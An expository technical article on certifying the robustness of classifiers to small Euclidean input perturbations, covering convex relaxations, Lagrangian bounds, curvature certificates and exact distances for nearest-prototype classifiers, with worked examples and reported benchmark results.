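# Convex relaxations for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes a classifier's decision

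## What is the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a label such as "3" or "8". If the classifier uses a neural network, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. For a given classifier and input, the minimal distance is the length of the smallest change that alters the label. If this distance is large, no small change can alter the label.

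Finding the smallest perturbation is an optimisation problem that is hard to solve for neural networks. A convex relaxation replaces it with an easier problem whose answer never exceeds the true minimum length, so no perturbation shorter than that answer can change the classifier's decision.

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values. Much of the work on images instead limits the largest change to any single pixel. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) concede that Euclidean perturbations may not be a realistic model of an attacker who alters images, but study them as a basic case with a clear geometry. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more practical reason, which is that robustness research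 increasingly perturbs a learned internal representation of the input to model changes of meaning, and Euclidean distance is the natural measure there.

### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

A classifier with $q$ classes computes $q$ numbers, the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_q(x)$, and returns the class with the highest score. Let $\hat{x}$ be the input under study and $i$ its class. The margin against a rival class $j$ is

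$$m_j(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x).$$

At $\hat{x}$ every margin is positive, and the decision changes when one of them reaches zero. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. The minimal distance is the distance from $\hat{x}$ to the nearest boundary point where class $i$ is one of the tied classes.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, and Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming*, both split the task by rival class. For each $j \neq i$ they solve

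$$\min_x \; \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_j(x) \le 0.$$

The square root of the optimal value is $d_j$, the distance to the nearest input at which class $j$ scores at least as high as class $i$. The minimal distance $d$ is the smallest of the $d_j$. Squaring the length does not change the minimiser, and it makes the objective a quadratic polynomial. If valid inputs must obey limits, such as each pixel lying between 0 and 1, one can add these limits as constraints, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) does.

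### The linear case

Suppose every score is a linear function of the input, $f_k(x) = w_k^\top x + b_k$. Then the margin against class $j$ is also linear, $m_j(x) = w^\top x + b$ with $w = w_i - w_j$ and $b = b_i - b_j$, and the boundary between the two classes is a hyperplane.

A perturbation $r$ changes this margin by $w^\top r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of that change is at most $\|w\|\,\|r\|$, so $r$ cannot bring the margin down to zero unless $\|r\| \ge m_j(\hat{x})/\|w\|$. The perturbation $r = -m_j(\hat{x})\,w/\|w\|^2$, which runs perpendicular to the hyperplane, does the job with exactly that length. Hence

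$$d_j = \frac{m_j(\hat{x})}{\|w\|}.$$

The problem has to be solved for every rival class, not just the runner-up, as an example with three classes shows. The input is $\hat{x} = (2, 1)$ and the class scores are $f_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, $f_2 = 0$ and $f_3 = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$. At $\hat{x}$ the scores are 10, 0 and 7, so the classifier returns class 1 and the runner-up is class 3. The margin against class 3 is 3 and the corresponding $w = (1, 0)$ has length 1, which gives a distance of 3. The margin against class 2 is 10, but $w = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so the distance is only 2. The nearest change of decision is therefore to class 2, which has the lowest score at $\hat{x}$. The perturbation is $(-1.2, -1.6)$, and at the new point $(0.8, -0.6)$ classes 1 and 2 tie at zero.

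### Where a ReLU network stops being convex

Many neural networks alternate linear maps with the function $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which acts on each neuron separately. For an input $x^0$, hidden layer $l$ computes $x^l = \text{ReLU}(W^l x^{l-1} + b^l)$, and the scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer. The condition $m_j \le 0$ is therefore linear in the last hidden layer's values, and the only nonlinear constraints come from the ReLUs.

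Kuvshinov and Günnemann, like several earlier authors, rewrite a single ReLU $u = \max(0, t)$ as three conditions:

$$u \ge 0, \qquad u \ge t, \qquad u(u - t) = 0.$$

The equality forces $u$ to be either $0$ or $t$, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. Each inequality describes a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, but the equality does not. For example, the pairs $(t, u) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ satisfy all three conditions, while their midpoint $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$ violates the equality because $u(u - t) = \tfrac{1}{4}$ there. The objective is convex and the other constraints are linear, so the problem's non-convexity comes entirely from these equalities, one for each hidden neuron.

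One approach is to treat each neuron's two options separately. Once every neuron has a fixed choice between $0$ and $t$, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that $n$ neurons give up to $2^n$ combinations, a number with 91 digits for 300 neurons. Exact methods try to avoid checking most of them. Each combination corresponds to a flat-sided region of input space on which the network is linear, and the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) searches these regions outwards from $\hat{x}$. It keeps a list of region faces ordered by distance from $\hat{x}$, takes the nearest, examines the region behind it, adds that region's faces to the list, and repeats until it meets the decision boundary. Exact methods have long been confined to small networks. The experiments in *Provably Minimally-Distorted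 Adversarial Examples* (2017), which start from an attack's result and search for the closest adversarial example, used fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

There are theoretical reasons for this. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs, so no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer. Approximation can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimal distance within a factor of about $\ln n$, although their theorem measures distance as the sum of absolute changes, not as Euclidean distance.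 The hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that they remain hard when small random noise is added to every weight. All of these are worst-case results, so they don't show how hard the problem is for a typical trained network.

### Attacks and certificates

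Even when the exact distance $d$ is unknown, one can bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the decision. Any such perturbation it finds is at least as long as the smallest one, so its length is an upper bound on $d$.

The quality of the upper bound depends on the search. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the linear formula to step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times shorter on average than those of the fast gradient sign method, an earlier single-step attack, but they are not guaranteed to be the shortest. In 2023, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues alternated DeepFool's steps with a projection that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular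 of the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the median length from 0.15 to 0.10. Treating DeepFool's median as the true distance would therefore have overstated that network's typical robustness by at least half.

An attack that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because it gives no bound. The search may have stopped in a poor local optimum, and a better one may succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence, show that it withstands the known attacks, and then see stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

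A certificate is a proven lower bound on $d$, so no perturbation shorter than the certificate can change the decision, however it is found. The simplest kind uses a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin can never change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then $m_j(\hat{x})/L$ is a lower bound on $d_j$. This bound is exact for a linear classifier, where $L = \|w\|$. For a deep network, the quick way to get $L$ is to multiply together the largest amplification of each layer, but Brau and colleagues note that the product is usually far too pessimistic. A certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable, so if the label is wrong at $\hat{x}$, it stays wrong nearby.

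Zhang points out that a small certificate may mean either that the network is fragile or that the proof is loose. An attack can settle which. If it finds a perturbation whose length equals the certificate, both equal $d$. If it finds only longer ones, $d$ lies between the certificate and the length of the shortest one found.

### Why relaxing gives a lower bound

A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex program is also a global minimum, and standard solvers find one efficiently for common types such as linear and convex quadratic programs.

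Let $S$ be the set of points that satisfy all the constraints of the original problem, and let $S'$ be a larger set that contains it. The minimum over $S'$ cannot be higher than the minimum over $S$, and it is lower if one of the added points does better. A convex relaxation replaces the non-convex $S$ with a convex $S'$, so the square root of its optimal value is a certified lower bound on the distance to class $j$, though the bound may be loose. Lowering the objective also gives a lower bound, which is the idea behind Lagrangian multipliers.

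The relaxation gap is the difference between the true optimum and the relaxed one, and the relaxation is exact when this gap is zero. When the gap is not zero, the solution of the relaxed problem usually combines an input with neuron values that the network would not compute from that input.

The gap can determine the outcome in practice. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods at the same radius on one CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. They reported a verified accuracy (the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust) of 2.5% with the established method α-CROWN and 63.5% with their own.

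### Fixing the radius instead

Comparisons like this one rest on a slightly different question. Instead of asking how far the boundary is, most verification methods choose a radius $\rho$ in advance and ask how small the margin can become within it:

$$p_j(\rho) = \min_x \; m_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \rho.$$

This is the fixed-radius problem. If $p_j(\rho) > 0$ for every rival $j$, no perturbation of length up to $\rho$ changes the decision, and $\rho$ is a certificate. The same ReLU constraints make this problem non-convex too, so verifiers also relax it. A relaxed value above zero for every rival is enough, since the true $p_j(\rho)$ is at least as large. Fixing a radius also limits the inputs to each ReLU, and many relaxations need these limits, called pre-activation bounds.

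A binary search over radii turns the answers into a lower bound on the distance. If an attack has found a perturbation of length 2, then $d$ lies between 0 and 2, and the search starts at $\rho = 1$. If the relaxation proves robustness there, the search moves to 1.5, and if the relaxation fails at 1.5, the search moves to 1.25. Each round halves the search interval, so ten rounds narrow it to about 0.002. The largest radius with a proof is the certificate. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so ten rounds take up to 90 convex programs per input.

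A failed proof at 1.5 does not show that an adversarial example exists at that distance, because the relaxation may be too loose. Once the search has lowered the upper end of the interval, that end is therefore no longer a proven upper bound on $d$, only a radius at which this relaxation failed to give a proof. The lower end is always a valid lower bound because it has been proved. Relaxing the minimal-distance problem directly avoids the search and needs no initial guess of the radius, which Kuvshinov and Günnemann give as an advantage.

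### A one-neuron example

A one-neuron example, modelled on the problem that Zhang analyses, is useful for comparing relaxations because the answer is known. The input is a single number, $\hat{x} = -a$ with $a \ge 0$, and the decision changes when $\text{ReLU}(x) \ge 1$. The margin $m(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x)$ is 1 for $x \le 0$ and then falls to zero at $x = 1$, so the minimal distance is $1 + a$. The fixed-radius problem gives the same distance, because the smallest margin within radius $\rho$ is $1 - \max(0, \rho - a)$, which is positive exactly when $\rho < 1 + a$.

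With $z$ for the output of the neuron, the problem in constraint form is

$$\min_{x, z} \; (x + a)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge 0, \quad z \ge x, \quad z(z - x) = 0, \quad z \ge 1.$$

Since $z \ge 1$ rules out $z = 0$, the equality forces $z = x$, and so $x \ge 1$. Without the equality, the program is convex, but the point $x = -a$, $z = 1$ becomes feasible. It gives the neuron an output of 1 without moving the input, so the lower bound is 0. The rate-of-change argument gives a better bound. A ReLU's output never changes faster than its input, so raising the output from 0 to 1 takes a step of at least 1, whatever $a$ is. That bound is exact for $a = 0$ but otherwise falls short by $a$, because it ignores the distance the input must move before the output starts to increase.

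## How does a Lagrangian give a lower bound on the distance?

The Lagrangian method moves the constraint that the decision must change into the objective, weighted by a nonnegative number called the multiplier. For any such multiplier, the minimum of the new objective is at most the minimum of the original problem, so it gives a lower bound on the distance.

### Weak duality

Fix one rival class $j$ and write $f(x)$, without a subscript, for the margin $m_j(x)$ against it. The margin is continuous and positive at $\hat{x}$, so the nearest input with $f(x) \le 0$ has $f(x) = 0$ exactly. The problem is therefore

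$$\min_x \; \tfrac12\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = 0,$$

and its optimal value is $\tfrac12 d_j^2$. The factor $\tfrac12$ only simplifies the derivatives. For a multiplier $\eta$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(x, \eta) = \tfrac12\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \eta f(x).$$

Let $D(\eta)$ be the minimum of $L(x, \eta)$ over all $x$, with no constraint. At the nearest boundary point $x^*$ the margin is zero, so the added term vanishes and $L(x^*, \eta) = \tfrac12 d_j^2$. A minimum over all $x$ cannot be higher than the value at one particular $x$. Hence

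$$D(\eta) \le \tfrac12 d_j^2 \quad \text{for every } \eta.$$

This inequality is weak duality. Whenever $D(\eta)$ is positive, $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ is therefore a certificate. The dual problem, which maximises $D(\eta)$ over $\eta$, gives the best certificate of this kind. Negative multipliers give no certificate, because $L(\hat{x}, \eta) = \eta f(\hat{x})$ is then negative and $D(\eta)$ is at most $L(\hat{x}, \eta)$.

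In the linear example with $\hat{x} = (2, 1)$ and the margin $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the minimiser of the Lagrangian for a given $\eta$ is $\hat{x} - \eta(3, 4)$, which gives $D(\eta) = 10\eta - 12.5\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.2$ the certificate is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The best choice is $\eta = 0.4$, where the minimiser is $(0.8, -0.6)$ and the certificate is 2, the exact distance.

The argument requires the global minimum of $L$, which can be hard to find for a neural network. A solver that stops in a local minimum that is not global returns a value above $D(\eta)$. That value may also be above $\tfrac12 d_j^2$, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. If $L$ is not convex in $x$, finding its global minimum can be as hard as the original problem.

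### What the squared length contributes

The Hessian of a function, its matrix of second derivatives, describes the function's curvature at each point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and a smooth function is convex exactly when no eigenvalue is negative anywhere. The Hessian of $\tfrac12\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ is the identity matrix $I$, so this function has curvature 1 in every direction. Adding it to $\eta f$ raises every eigenvalue by 1, so the sum is convex if no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $\eta f$ is below $-1$ anywhere. The usual alternative measure of length, the largest change to a single pixel, does not have positive curvature in every direction, so adding it does not have this effect.

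A one-dimensional function makes this concrete. Let $\hat{x} = 0$ and $f(x) = 1 - x - \tfrac12 x^2$, which has curvature $-1$ everywhere and reaches zero at $x = \sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$. The Lagrangian is

$$L(x, \eta) = \tfrac12(1 - \eta)x^2 - \eta x + \eta.$$

For $\eta < 1$ the Lagrangian is convex in $x$ and has a single minimum. For $\eta \ge 1$ it is unbounded below, so $D(\eta) = -\infty$. The best multiplier is $\eta = 1 - 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.42$, within the convex range. At this $\eta$ the Lagrangian is minimised at $x = \sqrt3 - 1$, which satisfies the constraint with equality, so the lower bound equals the true distance even though the constraint is not convex.

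### The curvature certificate

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) turns this cancellation into a certificate for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-t})$ and softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU given by $\log(1 + e^t)$. The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but the same cancellation can work on the quadratic form of its constraints.

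Suppose the eigenvalues of the Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$ lie between two numbers $m < 0$ and $M > 0$ at every input. The Hessian of the Lagrangian is $I + \eta \nabla^2 f(x)$. For $\eta \ge 0$ its eigenvalues are at least $1 + \eta m$, which is non-negative as long as $\eta \le -1/m$. For $\eta \le 0$ they are at least $1 + \eta M$, which is non-negative as long as $\eta \ge -1/M$. The Lagrangian is therefore convex in $x$ for

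$$-\frac{1}{M} \le \eta \le -\frac{1}{m}.$$

Within this range a solver can compute $D(\eta)$. The slope of $D$ at $\eta$ is $f(x_\eta)$, the margin at the minimiser, so $\eta$ is too small if this margin is positive and too large if it is negative. Singla and Feizi start in the middle of the range and halve it up to 30 times. For each $\eta$ they take up to 20 steps towards the minimiser. Each step computes one gradient of the network, replaces $f$ with a quadratic that has the largest curvature the bounds allow, and moves to the minimum of the resulting function.

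If the final minimiser has $f(x_\eta) = 0$, the certificate is exact. The minimiser is then a boundary point, so its distance from $\hat{x}$ is at least $d_j$, and by weak duality it is at most $d_j$. One can check this condition after the computation and so identify the inputs for which the method has found the true distance to the rival class.

The bound is smaller than the true distance when the search over $\eta$ ends at $-1/m$ and the margin at the minimiser is still positive. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the proved lower bound on the curvature is $m = -4$, although the true value is $-1$. The multiplier can then be at most $\tfrac14$, the minimiser is $x = \tfrac13$, and the certificate $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ is 0.65, while the true distance is 0.73. Singla and Feizi report the distance to the minimiser, which is 0.33 here. This is also a valid lower bound, but it is weaker because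 it omits the positive term $\eta f(x_\eta)$.

The method extends to the fixed-radius problem, where the squared length appears in the constraint. The Lagrangian is $f(x) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - \rho^2)$ with $\eta \ge 0$, and it is convex for every $\eta \ge -m$. Convexity sets no upper limit on $\eta$ because the multiplier scales the squared-distance term, which adds positive curvature. The bound is exact if the minimiser lies at distance $\rho$ from $\hat{x}$. Since the minimiser satisfies $x - \hat{x} = -\nabla f(x)/\eta$, this happens when the margin is steep compared with $\rho$ times the curvature bound, so it is more likely for small radii.

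### Bounding the curvature layer by layer

All of this depends on having valid numbers for $m$ and $M$. With one hidden layer and activation function $\sigma$, the margin has the form $\sum_i v_i\, \sigma(w_i^\top x + b_i)$ plus a constant, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights for neuron $i$. Its Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \sigma''(w_i^\top x + b_i)\, w_i w_i^\top.$$

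The Hessian depends on the input only through $\sigma''$, which stays between about $-0.096$ and $0.096$ for the sigmoid and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus. If we take the limit that makes $v_i \sigma''$ largest for each neuron, we get a fixed matrix whose largest eigenvalue serves as $M$. Taking the limit that makes it smallest gives a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue serves as $m$. Both bounds hold for every input, but they are computed as if all neurons reached their worst curvature at once, which may never happen.

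For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi derived an exact formula for the Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer, and then bounded each term. For a network with $L$ layers, counting the final linear map, every eigenvalue is at most

$$K = h \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} r_l^2\, s_l$$

in absolute value. Here $h$ is the largest possible $|\sigma''|$. The number $r_l$ limits how fast the values entering layer $l$'s activations can change as the input moves. It starts as $r_1 = \|W^1\|$ and grows by the rule $r_l = g\|W^l\|\, r_{l-1}$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $g$ is the steepest slope of the activation. The number $s_l$ limits how much the margin can change per unit change in any one neuron of layer $l$, and it comes from multiplying absolute weights backwards from the output. One then sets $M = K$ and $m = -K$.

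$K$ depends on the weights and the two classes but not on the input, so computing it takes a few matrix products per pair of classes. It is also differentiable in the weights, so a training procedure can add it to the loss as a penalty.

### A closed-form radius

A Taylor expansion gives a simpler bound that needs no optimisation. Let $f_0$ be the margin at $\hat{x}$, $G$ the length of its gradient there, and $K$ the curvature bound. At distance $t$ from $\hat{x}$ the gradient has changed by at most $Kt$, so the margin is at least $f_0 - Gt - \tfrac12 K t^2$. This stays positive until

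$$t = \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2K f_0} - G}{K}.$$

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives this radius and the condition under which it is larger than a bound based on the margin's steepest slope. With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 1 and curvature of at most 1, the radius is $\sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$, whereas a linear function with the same margin and gradient has its boundary at distance 1. The quadratic in the one-dimensional example has its boundary at exactly this radius, so these three numbers alone cannot give a better bound.

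If the margin's slope can reach 2, the rate-of-change bound gives 0.5, and the Taylor radius is larger whenever $K$ is below 4. At $K = 4$ both are 0.5. The Lagrangian certificate $\sqrt{2D(\eta)}$ was 0.65 in that case. It is never smaller than the Taylor radius computed from the same $K$, because it uses the network's actual margin and needs $K$ only to guarantee convexity.

The expansion also gives an upper bound on the distance. After a step of length $t$ against the gradient, the margin is at most $f_0 - Gt + \tfrac12 K t^2$. If $G^2 \ge 2K f_0$, this bound reaches zero, which proves that an adversarial example exists without searching for one. With $f_0 = G = 1$ and $K = 0.4$, the two expansions place the distance to the rival class between 0.85 and 1.38. Entesari and colleagues applied both expansions to a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14. They proved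 that 47.16% of the test images were correctly classified and robust, and that 645 of the 10,000 images had an adversarial example within the radius. The network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 47.16% and 49.74%.

The curvature bound only needs to hold near the input. A theorem in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the largest Hessian norm in a ball around $\hat{x}$. Entesari and colleagues bound how far the gradient can move from its value at $\hat{x}$. Both can give smaller constants than a bound over all pairs of inputs.

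### Results on small networks

Singla and Feizi tested their certificate mainly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. They compared it with CROWN, a 2018 bound propagation method that α-CROWN later refined. The table shows mean certificates for sigmoid networks over 150 correctly classified images. "Penalty" means the training loss included a small multiple of $K$, and "penalty and attack" means training also used the worst-case inputs found by the fixed-radius method.

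| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Penalty | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Penalty and attack | 0.43 | 1.55 |
| 3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Penalty | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 3 | Penalty and attack | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Penalty | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| 4 | Penalty and attack | 0.40 | 1.06 |

On networks with standard training, the curvature certificate was larger than CROWN's at two layers but about 43 times smaller at four. Training with the penalty reversed the four-layer result and lowered that network's accuracy only from 98.4% to 97.4%. The penalty also made the network more robust, raising its accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 from 83% to 92%. Verified accuracy at the same radius rose much more, from 0% to 90%, so most of that improvement came from a tighter proof.

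The share of exact certificates also grew with the penalty. For two-layer networks, the minimiser lay on the boundary for 2% of test images without the penalty and 44% with a stronger penalty. Strongly penalised networks with three and four layers reached 23% and 20%, though the four-layer network's accuracy fell to 95.2%. For the fixed-radius problem at 0.5, the answer was exact on every test image for all three strongly penalised networks.

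At a radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi reported verified accuracies of 70%, 58% and 53% for networks with two, three and four layers. The best figures for COAP and CROWN-IBP, two other certified training methods of the period, were about 45%. However, by default Singla and Feizi computed certificates only against the runner-up class. On average the runner-up was the nearest of the rivals they tried, but for a given image the nearest change of decision may be to another class. Their verified accuracies are therefore upper estimates of what the method would prove against all nine rivals. They left CIFAR-10 out of this comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

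### Why depth is a problem

The main weakness is that a single curvature bound for the whole input space loosens rapidly as layers are added. The bound contains the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms, and that product is already a loose upper bound on slope. Singla and Feizi measured the effect on sigmoid networks trained on adversarial examples by comparing $K$ with the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at any test image, averaging both over pairs of classes.

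| Layers | Largest measured curvature | Proved bound $K$ | Measured, with penalty | Proved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

The measured curvatures are only lower estimates, since inputs outside the test set may have higher curvature. Even so, a curvature bound $K$ in the hundreds of thousands makes the certificate useless. The minimiser satisfies $x - \hat{x} = -\eta \nabla f(x)$ with $\eta$ at most $1/K$, so its distance from $\hat{x}$ cannot exceed the margin's steepest slope divided by $K$. Without the penalty, the verified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 95% for two-layer networks and zero for three- and four-layer networks. Curvature bounds that hold only near the input raised the mean certificate of a standard two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58, but a simple extension to deeper networks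 brought no significant gain.

Later work mostly applied the same idea to different networks. Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of a composition of functions directly, which also covers convolutional and residual networks. If no layer stretches distances, their bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds rather than a product. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained with their penalty had a verified accuracy of 52% at radius 36/255, compared with 43% for the same architecture trained with a slope-based method.

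In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi (2022) avoided the problem by applying the certificate only to a shallow part of the network. The shallow part is a softplus network with one hidden layer, and its input comes from a deep convolutional network that never increases the distance between two inputs. Any perturbation of the image therefore moves the shallow part's input by at most the same length, so a certificate for the shallow part also holds for the image. With 41 convolutional layers, verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from 56% to 66%. They also changed the pooling layers, so the gain is not due to the certificate alone. The method solves one convex program per rival class. On CIFAR-100, they checked only the ten of the 100 classes with the highest scores, leaving the others without a proof. The networks that Brau and colleagues describe,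 which have a known limit on slope and a linear final layer, need only one evaluation to give a certificate.

The most recent extension, *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), uses the Hessian at $\hat{x}$ and a bound $T$ on how fast the Hessian can change. At distance $t$ the margin is then at least $f_0 - Gt - \tfrac12\kappa t^2 - \tfrac16 T t^3$, where $\kappa$ is the strongest downward curvature at $\hat{x}$, or zero if there is none. If the margin and gradient length are both 1, there is no downward curvature at $\hat{x}$, and $T = 1$, the radius is 0.88, compared with 0.73 from a curvature bound of 1. The improvement is guaranteed only for small enough radii, and $T$ also has to come from a layer-by-layer bound. The computation already produces the quantities that the cruder bounds use, so one can compute all the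 bounds and keep the largest radius.

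## For which classifiers can the distance be computed exactly?

The minimal distance for a linear classifier has a closed formula. A convex program gives the true distance at every input for classifiers that compare the input with stored examples and for classifiers whose margin is a quadratic function of the input. For ReLU networks, a short calculation gives the true distance at some inputs and a lower bound at the rest.

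### Nearest-prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier stores labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. If the prototypes are the whole training set, this is the nearest-neighbour classifier. Training can instead place fewer prototypes where they classify best.

Let $w$ be a prototype of the current class and $w'$ a prototype of any other class. An input $x$ is at least as close to $w'$ as to $w$ when $\|x - w'\|^2 \le \|x - w\|^2$. Both sides contain the term $\|x\|^2$, which cancels and leaves

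$$2(w' - w)^\top x \;\ge\; \|w'\|^2 - \|w\|^2.$$

This inequality is linear in $x$ and holds on the $w'$ side of the hyperplane halfway between the two prototypes. The region where $w'$ is at least as close as every prototype $w$ of the current class is defined by one such inequality for each $w$, so it is a convex polyhedron. The union of these regions over all rival prototypes is usually not convex, but the distance to it is the smallest of the distances to the individual regions. Each of those distances can be found by solving one convex quadratic program (QP), which minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ under the linear inequalities for that $w'$.

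Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, introduced this formulation and corrected an earlier claim that the smallest perturbation always points straight at a training example of another class. For example, if $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$ and the only prototypes are $(2, 0)$ from the current class and $(2, 2)$ from a rival class, the decision boundary is the line $x_2 = 1$, halfway between the prototypes. The nearest point on this line is $(0, 1)$, at a distance of 1, while the straight path to the rival crosses it at $(1, 1)$, at a distance of 1.41.

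Suppose the current class has a second prototype at $(0, 2)$. Now the input must also satisfy $x_1 \ge 1$, and the nearest change of decision really is at $(1, 1)$. Dropping one of the two inequalities enlarges the region and gives a lower bound. With a single inequality the QP has a closed solution, the distance to the halfway hyperplane:

$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - w'\|^2 - \|\hat{x} - w\|^2}{2\,\|w' - w\|}.$$

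Here it equals $(8 - 4)/(2 \cdot 2) = 1$ for either prototype of the current class. In general, one takes the largest value over $w$, because the input must cross all of these hyperplanes, and then the smallest over $w'$. The bound is exact if the nearest point on the chosen hyperplane also satisfies the omitted inequalities, which can be checked without solving a QP. In the example, this check fails because $(0, 1)$ is still closest to the prototype at $(0, 2)$.

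A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on MNIST has about 54,000 rival prototypes for each test image. Wang and colleagues try the nearest rivals first and discard any whose closed-form bound exceeds the shortest perturbation found so far, so they solve an average of only 2.5 QPs per image. Over 100 test images, the exact distance averaged 1.49, the closed-form bound averaged 1.37, and the best earlier attack, which used a smooth approximation of the classifier, averaged 1.62.

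The method takes much more computation when the classifier takes a vote among the $K$ nearest training examples. With $K = 3$ and two classes, the rival class needs two of the three votes. Each choice of two rival examples and one remaining example gives its own polyhedron, and the number of choices grows exponentially with $K$. Wang and colleagues therefore computed lower and upper bounds instead of the exact distance. When they classified the digits 0 and 8, the mean lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 for $K = 1$, but 2.18 and 3.79 for $K = 9$.

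The cancellation of $\|x\|^2$ also depends on the classifier using Euclidean distance. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) works out how hard the exact problem is for other combinations of classifier distance and perturbation measure when input values lie between 0 and 1. The table's rows give the classifier's distance, and its columns give the perturbation measure.

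| Classifier's distance | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Largest single difference | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If only one inequality is kept, the problem in the last row can be solved in time at most proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ input values. Lower bounds can therefore be found quickly even where the exact distance is too hard to compute. The two NP-hard entries in the first row remain NP-hard even with one inequality.

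#### How the prototypes perform on MNIST

Voráček and Hein also trained 4,000 prototypes on MNIST to maximize the closed-form bound, capped so that a few images would not dominate. Over the test set, the exact distance averaged 1.99 and the closed-form bound averaged 1.86. Part of this gap arises because the exact distance is computed only over perturbed images with valid pixel values. An older bound, which uses only the triangle inequality, averaged 0.39. It is half the difference between the distances to the nearest rival prototype and the nearest prototype of the current class. The exact computation took about half a second per image.

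The next table compares classifiers at a radius of 1.58. GloRob and OrthConv are neural networks whose design limits how fast their scores can change. The last column gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. For the neural networks, this limit comes from attacks.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Earlier prototype model (GLVQ) | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
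| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRob | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| OrthConv | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |

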